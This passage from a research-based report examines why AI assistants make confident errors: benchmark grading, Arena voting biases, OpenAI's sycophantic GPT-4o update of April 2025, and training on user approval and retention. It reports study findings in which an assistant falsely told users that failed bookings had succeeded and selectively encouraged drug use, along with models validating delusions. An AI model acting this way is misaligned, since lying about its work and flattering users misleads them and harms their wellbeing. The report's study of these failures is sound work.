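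The firm also reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. By that measure, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 33%. In autumn 2026, rates among leading models ran from 4% to 59%:

- GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort: 59% (from Artificial Analysis's November article "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index").
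- Claude Opus 5.5, at maximum effort: 50% (from its October article "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1", like the next two figures).
- Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort: 11%.
- Gemini 4 Argon: 4%.

The lowest rate on the December page is still 4%, now shared by Argon and by Carbon at medium effort. In April, on the older questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%.

A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since one that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. The third-lowest rate in December, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can also get a high score without a low rate. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly, and its score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Because an error loses only one point, a model can guess often and still score well if it is usually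 right.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, as one of nine tests in the firm's main index of model quality. This partly meets the request of Kalai and colleagues, who wanted such penalties in all the main tests.

### What abstaining costs

Every fix that encourages models to abstain also loses some right answers. After the listener training, Mistral-7B abstained on 25% of trivia questions, up from 0.8%. When asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, it had correctly answered "Upside Down" before the training, but afterwards it said it wasn't familiar with her work. The share of right answers that the simulated listener accepted fell from 76% to 55%. The loss was much smaller for the chat version of Llama 3 70B, whose abstentions rose only from about 2% to 5%.

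Whether withholding doubtful answers is worth the lost correct ones depends on how bad an error is. Suppose that withholding takes the model described earlier from 75 right and 25 wrong out of 100 questions to 37 right and 2 wrong. If each error loses one point, its score falls from 50 to 35. If each error loses three, its score rises from 0 to 31. The two approaches break even at a penalty of about 1.65 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 62%. That threshold might be too strict for a pub quiz and too lenient for questions about drug doses.

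Users may also dislike a more cautious assistant. Kim and colleagues' participants were less keen to use a system that said "I'm not sure", and Hosking and colleagues' raters disliked refusals. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured which answers people accepted, but not whether they would want to use the more cautious assistant again. If a company adopted a better test and trained a more honest model, users could therefore rate that model lower.

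### Tests, raters or both?

The two explanations predict different behaviour. If grading is the cause, models should rarely abstain on questions that have an answer key, but grading should not train them to drop hedges, because a grader that checks only for the correct year would give "I think it was 1950, but I'm not certain" full marks. If raters' preferences are the cause, hedges should disappear too, including from advice and other replies that have no answer key. Grading can therefore explain why an assistant says "1957" instead of "I don't know", but not why it leaves out "I think", which raters' preferences can explain.

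The effects can also add up. Suppose a developer scores answers with the penalty at $t = 0.75$, but also adds a reward model's score, which favours a confident answer over an abstention by 0.41 points, as in the earlier worked example. Answering now pays if

$$p - 3(1-p) + 0.41 > 0,$$

that is, if $p$ is above about 65% instead of 75%. The assistant would guess more often than the penalty intended. With no penalty, it would gain by answering even if it had no chance of being right.

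Accuracy-based training and preference training can each encourage confident errors without the other. Damani and colleagues produced near-total confidence using accuracy-based training without raters, while in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, preference training made honest admissions of ignorance rare without an accuracy test. Neither result holds in every case. The small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution* did not become more confident when trained with a reward model that penalised hedging, and Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories.

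Comparisons of finished models can't show whether rewarding human preferences or rewarding correctness causes overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, average calibration error rose from about 0.06 to 0.22 in the usual chat format. But post-training can combine example replies, human preferences and rewards for correctness, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The paper also found that models were, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. Neither kind of reward obviously explains that difference.

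The spread in models' rates on AA-Omniscience, from 4% to 59%, is hard to explain by grading alone, because all the leading developers face much the same public benchmarks. The benchmarks may well encourage guessing, but developers evidently have a lot of room to resist. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence what developers aim for, probably more strongly at some companies than at others.

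A cleaner experiment would train four copies of one base model with a correctness reward, a human-preference reward, both, or neither. Researchers would then ask all four the same questions, including some unanswerable ones, and count abstentions and hedges separately. If the grading account is right, correctness training should reduce abstentions but not hedges. If preference training removes hedges even from correct answers, better accuracy tests won't be enough to restore them.

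## Do public voting leaderboards reward confident errors?

Public voting leaderboards sometimes reward confident errors, but nobody knows how often, or whether confidence is the reason. Voters tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers, and they sometimes choose false ones. To show that false answers win because they sound confident, researchers would have to record both the accuracy and the wording of the answers people voted on. No published analysis seems to have done this.

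### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor asks any question, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Arena gives each model a single score, whereas a reward model scores each answer. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists a model. More votes make a score more precise, but they don't help if most voters can't tell whether 1950 or 1957 is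 the right year.

Visitors choose their own questions, so they can test a model on something they know well, but often they don't. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations in which users had compared models' answers, and most weren't about facts. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

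Some voters may not read both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small voting site run at a research conference and online, counted votes only from people who had enough time to read both. Of 1,685 votes, 77% passed this and the site's other checks.

### Length, formatting and style control

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much of a model's score came from its style. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

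$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, $z_f$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's weight. For length, the researchers divided the difference by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

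Length had by far the largest weight. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. But longer answers may be better, for instance because they show the reasoning step by step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate a preference for length itself from a preference for better answers that happen to be longer.

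*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found a similar result in a much broader analysis of about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. The analysis added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. With all measures included, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, or a 52.6% chance in an otherwise even contest. The corresponding figures for the increase in odds were 8% for length and 17% for a more varied vocabulary. Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subject areas tested, including health and law.

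The link with bold text was much weaker when users had asked at least one follow-up question before voting (3%, compared with 16% when they asked only one question). These users may have read more closely, but they chose to continue the conversation, so they may also differ in other ways.

Adjusting for style changes the ranking a lot. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. However, the adjusted ranking isn't clearly better. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of capability, adjusting for formatting slightly reduced the agreement with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Good models may also format their answers well, so the adjustment may remove some of the evidence that they are good.

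Andy Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena votes from 11 features of the answers' style, without using their meaning. The method ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 58.5% when the two models had similar overall win rates, so style isn't only a sign of which model is stronger. Flattery made no significant difference.

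All this evidence is correlational. A firm test would show voters the same content in different formats, which none of these analyses did.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations, like a confident tone, make an answer look reliable even to voters who don't check them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found that answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 of the conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

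Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in the voting formula, and irrelevant ones had nearly the same weight, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that voters punished them. An irrelevant citation gives the reader an unfounded reason to believe a claim, though the claim may still be true.

Other results from the project suggest that votes do carry information about quality. Three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons and agreed with 68% of the votes that weren't ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. On factual questions, voters preferred the version with search. This may be because its answers were more accurate, but they also tended to contain more names, dates and statistics, and such details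 can impress readers even when wrong.

### False answers that win

Surge AI gave the harshest assessment of Arena's votes, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 it re-examined. In one case, the winning answer to a user's question about cake pans claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly explained that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

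Surge AI has a commercial interest in this result. It sells human evaluation and later announced a competing leaderboard, Antidote, on which experts grade the answers. Surge AI also doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes or what it counted as disagreement.

The 52% is hard to interpret. If every vote was a choice between two answers, Surge's reviewers agreed with the voters about as often as they would by chance. Yet the experts in *Search Arena* agreed with 68% of votes, and Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many independent tests. Random votes couldn't produce that correlation. These are different sites with different questions, so Arena's general votes could be worse. The cake-pan vote shows that a false answer can win, but the 52% doesn't estimate how often that happens, because a reviewer can also disagree with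 a vote when neither answer is false.

According to Surge, the user chose the wrong cake-pan answer "because the answer looked more confident", but a single vote can't show why the user chose it. The user may have preferred it because it was longer or better formatted, or because they owned only a round pan and liked being told it would work.

Larger datasets haven't settled the question either. Liu measured hedging as one of the 11 features but reported no result for it, and neither Liu nor Zilinskas and colleagues recorded which answers were correct. The best evidence that confidence helps false answers therefore still comes from experiments such as Hosking and colleagues', in which crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts. Arena's voters could easily make the same mistake, but nobody has measured whether they do.

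### Are popular models more truthful?

If voters often rewarded false answers, models with high Arena scores might be less accurate than others. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, compared Arena scores with results on its own benchmark, Phare. Its first report, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), warned that the most popular models are not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination.

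*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), a later report on more models, found that a model's Arena score strongly predicts how accurately it answers factual questions but has almost no connection with whether it challenges a false assumption in the question. For example, Phare asked models which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. The premise came from a satirical story, but one model replied that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a secret agreement, and gave the plan a name.

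That answer is a confident error that also agrees with the user. Berenstein suggests that voters may prefer models that don't contradict them. This is possible, but a missing correlation is weak evidence for it. If voters mainly punished contradiction, the more popular models should be worse at challenging false assumptions, not equally good. Perhaps few visitors ask such questions, or a preference for agreement cancels out the advantage of more capable models.

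*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) also presented 17 models with false or controversial claims, introduced either tentatively ("Could it be true that...") or firmly ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten were significantly less likely to debunk a claim when it was introduced firmly, and their accuracy fell by up to 15%. This is sycophancy in response to the user's confidence, not the assistant's. Dora suspects that preference training causes this behavior, but the benchmark measured only the models' answers, not whether people liked them.

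When Le Jeune and colleagues told the 17 models to be brief, 11 became significantly worse at resisting misinformation. Explaining why a question rests on a false assumption takes space, so some of the votes that go to longer answers may be deserved.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Companies can also adapt their models to voters' tastes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard, according to Surge AI. Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this was not the version Meta had released to the public. Surge shows the Arena version responding to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but no answer. This episode is good evidence that a company can tune a model's style for voters, but it isn't evidence that the tuned version made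 more factual errors.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score is using best-of-N selection, with voters in place of a reward model. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will get lucky votes, so the highest score will tend to be too high. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered the paper point by point.

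| Singh and colleagues' claim | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Publishing only the best of several versions inflates scores. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes come in. |
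| Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. |
| Only a few favoured companies could test many versions in private. | The testing policy has been public since March 2024, and any company may submit several versions. |
| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't apply to Arena's human votes. |

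LMArena is right about the identical copies, although the example also shows that a gap of a few places means little. Its reply on access is less convincing. LMArena also promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every company may test several versions, so some companies may not have known this before.

The most important disagreement is about what choosing the top-scoring version rewards. Fresh votes remove the part of a score due to luck, but not the part due to pleasing voters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests 27 equally accurate versions whose appeal to voters has a standard deviation of 20 points. The most appealing one would be about 40 points above average, enough to win roughly 56% of votes against an average version, and new votes would not remove that lead.

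LMArena argues that any sizeable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". This is true only if whatever voters like counts as an improvement. If voters dislike hedges, the selected version will tend to hedge less, and its score will stay high even though it is no more accurate.

### What Arena has changed

Arena still lets companies test several unreleased versions under code names, see the results privately, and withdraw versions during testing. When a company releases a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants a score published before the model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, which addresses what went wrong with Llama 4. Willison had asked that companies disclose how many versions they tried, but the policy doesn't require this.

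Arena has also corrected for other biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, so Arena added both factors to the formula.

Some of Arena's newer leaderboards rely less on what people say they prefer. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". These come closer to measuring honesty than votes do, but they cover work by AI agents, not whether a chatbot admits that it doesn't know a date.

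Arena could add hedging to its style adjustment alongside length and bold text, since the formula accepts any feature that a program can count. That would stop a model from losing points just for writing "I think". But the adjustment would treat hedges on correct and incorrect answers alike. To reward a model for hedging only when it is likely to be wrong, someone would have to check the answers.

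## What happens when companies optimise for user approval and return visits?

Assistants can become more flattering and agreeable, and the company may not notice because its figures for approval and return visits go up. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025. Whether assistants also make more confident errors is less clear. Nearly all the evidence concerns agreement with the user, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether confident errors make users more or less likely to return.

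### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. In April, OpenAI combined several changes to it, including ones that affected user feedback, memory and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

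OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. The Wall Street Journal reported this in December 2025, and the blogger ziyunli quotes the report in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. People liked the resulting model, but the scores of pre-release versions that relied heavily on such signals barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Nothing in the quoted passages suggests that accuracy fell.

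*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the April version. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. This is a form of best-of-N selection with users' behaviour as the score, and it can favour flattery even if nothing in the training did.

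The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. OpenAI writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process to weigh against the good A/B results, and it finished rolling out HH on 25 April.

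Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GG was also too flattering. OpenAI didn't restore an older version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

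OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first and give testers' impressions more weight. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. The hallucination change matters most for confident errors, because OpenAI had previously used its hallucination tests more to track overall progress than to block launches. A version that pleased users but made more errors could therefore have been released. OpenAI has not said whether HH made more factual errors than GG.

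### From thumbs to return visits

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether users come back each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

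The HH trial contradicts that reasoning. Users returned to HH more often, but OpenAI withdrew it as a mistake. Return visits were therefore misleading in the same direction as thumbs ratings, at least over the length of the trial. They may be a better measure over months, but OpenAI has published no figures showing this.

The pressure to raise usage also continued. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal by making its product faster, more accurate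 or more flattering, and the number of daily users doesn't show which it did. OpenAI later reported record numbers of daily and weekly users in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

### Ratings of half a million Claude conversations

Anthropic's users also tend to approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled over 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier checked whether each conversation could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values, and whether there were signs that this had already happened. The table compares each group's share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated conversations.

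| What the conversation could distort | Example | Approval when distortion was a moderate or severe risk | Approval when it appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis without caveats | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to an ex-partner, and the user sends it | Above average | Well below average |

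The drop in the last column is less informative than it looks. The classifier identified distorted judgements and actions partly by users' expressions of regret, such as "I regretted it instantly", and people who express regret will tend to give poor ratings. Users who had adopted false beliefs said things like "you've opened my eyes" and mostly kept those beliefs, so they had no reason to give a thumbs-down, just as a user who believes "1957" has no reason to complain.

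However, Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. It mostly endorsed theories that users brought to the conversation, so the high ratings may show that users like being agreed with. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in only about one in 1,300.

The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask an assistant to judge their partner may be easier to please than people who ask for help with code, although the pattern held in every subject area the researchers examined.

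The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models shares this preference. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a risky reply, such as by asking Claude to make a personal decision. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used best-of-$N$ selection, which picked the highest-scoring of $N$ replies according to the reward model, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Increasing $N$ to 32 made little difference to the share of risky replies among those picked.

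This reward model neither reproduced nor counteracted the preference in the raw ratings. The result fits OpenAI's account that sycophancy grew after raw ratings weakened a more balanced signal. But this was only one test, on artificial prompts chosen to be difficult, and full training can change a model more than picking the best of 32 replies. A flat average could also hide opposite effects on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found for agreement with false beliefs.

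### Would people return to an assistant that takes their side?

Experiments can show whether agreement itself raises approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised them.

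Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they rated their likelihood of using the assistant again for similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The supportive version left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism.

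Tone mattered much less than content. In one of the imagined disputes, whether replies were warm or machine-like had no significant effect on their perceived quality or on people's willingness to return. Telling participants that a human had written the reply raised their ratings of it but did not change how much it influenced their view of the dispute, so distrust of AI did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

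The experiments do not show that people prefer flattery to a fair assessment. Under the live chat instructions, given in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the assistant treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The critical version may therefore sometimes have been wrong, and participants may have been avoiding unfair criticism. There was no neutral version for comparison because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

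Participants also said only that they would return, and nobody checked whether they did. The experiments concerned moral judgements, which have no answer key, so participants could not look up the answer as they could for a factual claim such as a publication date.

### Training directly on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained a small assistant, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. After each round of conversations, they updated the assistant using the ones with especially good or bad ratings.

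One of their four settings comes closer to rewarding a confident error than anything else in this line of research. Simulated users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted that the booking had failed. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

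The assistant's statement "Your flight is booked" was false and unhedged, and the user had not suggested it. But the assistant had seen the error message, so it was lying rather than guessing. The example therefore shows that ratings given too early can reward a false statement over an honest report of failure, but not that they reward an assistant for answering a question when it is unsure. A real traveller would also learn by the time they reached the airport that they had no booking, whereas the simulated conversations ended after two exchanges.

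In another setting, users described personal problems and wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who rewarded such encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this. Standard sycophancy tests often missed it too, and using another language model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led the assistant to manipulate users more subtly.

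The main weakness of this work is that its users were simulated. The researchers acknowledge that the feedback wasn't representative of real users in every setting, and argue only that some people plausibly behave this way.

Chai Research ran experiments on users of its app, which lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict how people would react to a reply. The labels were based on whether users kept chatting, whether they asked for a different reply and how many stars they gave. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one the models scored highest.

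In Irvine and colleagues' study, conversations became up to 70% longer. In a trial with at least 10,000 new users in each group, 30-day retention was more than 30% higher than for the same chatbot without a reward model. This is strong evidence that a company can raise actual return visits, not just people's stated willingness to return, by optimising for engagement. It isn't evidence that users were worse off, since they may have enjoyed better stories. The study did not measure accuracy, which matters little when the chatbot plays a fictional character.

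The same labels would be harmful in an assistant that answers factual questions. The correct answer "1950" would be labelled a failure if the user got what they needed and left, while the wrong answer "1957" would be labelled a success if the user wrote back "Are you sure?" Other engagement measures have similar problems. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also about the Chai app, concedes that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest", but then uses average time spent per user, which would reward the same unnecessary exchange.

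### Sycophancy and coldness in current models

Developers have known about these problems since at least 2025, but their models still give way to users under pressure. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. A language model played a user who kept pressing for a particular answer. In 390 scenarios, another model judged whether the assistant gave way or flattered the user. In 110 others, it judged whether the assistant responded properly to the user's feelings and choices.

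With ordinary instructions, the sycophancy failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. Almost all failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and tried both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models. If it failed on only one version, they kept that version, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

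Instructions that put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but also made their replies colder. The researchers counted a reply as cold if it ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings, or overrode the user's choices. For four models, they also tried balanced instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives the results for two of those models.

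| Model | Instructions | Sycophancy failures | Coldness and related failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The balanced instructions cut sycophancy by more than half in both models without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the benefit may be smaller on other tests.

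The side effect could mislead a company that relies on approval. If users like an assistant less after the company makes it more accurate, they may dislike hearing that they are wrong, or they may dislike the assistant's colder manner. Either could explain the complaints about GPT-5. If coldness is the cause, the company can fix the tone and keep the accuracy, but it can't identify the cause from an overall approval score. Nobody asked real users to rate the *FIGS* conversations, so it isn't known how much coldness lowers approval.

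Models that resist pressure may still guess. GPT-6-Astra had one of the lowest sycophancy rates of the eight, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest guessing rate among the leading models that Artificial Analysis tested in autumn 2026. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but it is still a reason not to use a sycophancy score to estimate how often a model makes confident errors.

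### Do misled users leave?

Optimising for return visits over a long enough period can sometimes teach a company to avoid errors, because users who are misled may eventually leave. This is the best argument for preferring return visits to ratings, which users give too early to reflect errors they find later. It holds only if users discover the error, blame the assistant for it and leave while the company is still measuring.

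A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on discovery. Suppose that when an assistant doesn't know, answering confidently instead of abstaining makes users 2 percentage points more likely to return. Of these answers, 40% are wrong, and a user who catches a wrong one becomes 50 points less likely to return. If users catch a share $d$ of the wrong answers, the change in retention, in percentage points, is

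$$2 - 0.4 \times 50 \times d = 2 - 20d.$$

Optimising for retention therefore rewards confident guessing if users catch fewer than one wrong answer in ten. Users will catch nearly all the errors that make a program crash, but they may catch almost none when the assistant gives the wrong year for an old paper on weather forecasts.

Errors that users notice can lead to improvements. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, many buyers returned a product once they learned that the assistant had misdescribed it. In both cases someone had found the error, but Sah and colleagues found that people are less inclined to check a confident adviser.

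Timing matters as well. *Blending Is All You Need* describes engagement at time $t$ as roughly $\alpha t^{\gamma}$, where $\alpha$ sets the starting level and $\gamma$ how quickly engagement declines. The ratio between two versions of a chatbot is then

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}\, t^{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}.$$

Suppose a misleading version starts 10% ahead, but its $\gamma$ is lower by 0.05 because users gradually find its errors. It is still about 1.5% ahead after five days, but it is slightly behind after seven and 7% behind after 30. A company that ended the trial after five days would choose the misleading version.

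Longer trials don't help if users never connect the harm with the assistant. Someone who follows bad advice about a relationship, for example, may blame the other person. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the effects of advice on people's lives come late and are hard to observe, so developers train on signals that are plentiful and immediate. Retention goals can make matters worse, because the best outcome for the user may be to need the assistant less.

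Some misled users even become more loyal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day while it endorsed their delusions. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. The claim was false, confident and flattering, and anyone who believed it would have had good reason to return. OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but heavy use is no proof of benefit. Researchers had earlier found the same problem with social media.

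People can also keep using a model for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some objected to losing it because they felt it understood them. Their attachment would raise the model's retention figures whether or not its answers were right.

OpenAI reversed course on HH two days after the launch because people complained in public. Retention played no part in the decision, since return visits in the trial had favoured HH and it was far too early to see users leave. People could complain because the flattery was obvious in ordinary replies. They would have had much less to notice in a version that gave more wrong dates in the same pleasant tone.

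No company seems to have published a trial that randomly assigns users to versions of an assistant that differ only in how often they hedge or abstain, and then counts who returns. Companies that already compare versions by return visits could run one. The closest substitute is Kim and colleagues' questionnaire, in which first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system. They might have felt differently after a month in which the hedges had helped them avoid mistakes.

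## How can a recommender's engagement rise without benefit to its users?

Engagement rises when a recommender serves people better, when it gets better at tempting them, or when they lose more by staying away. Usage figures can look the same in all three cases. Video sites and social media companies ran into this problem years before AI assistants became popular, and economists have since measured it without relying on the companies' own figures.

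### What a recommender optimises

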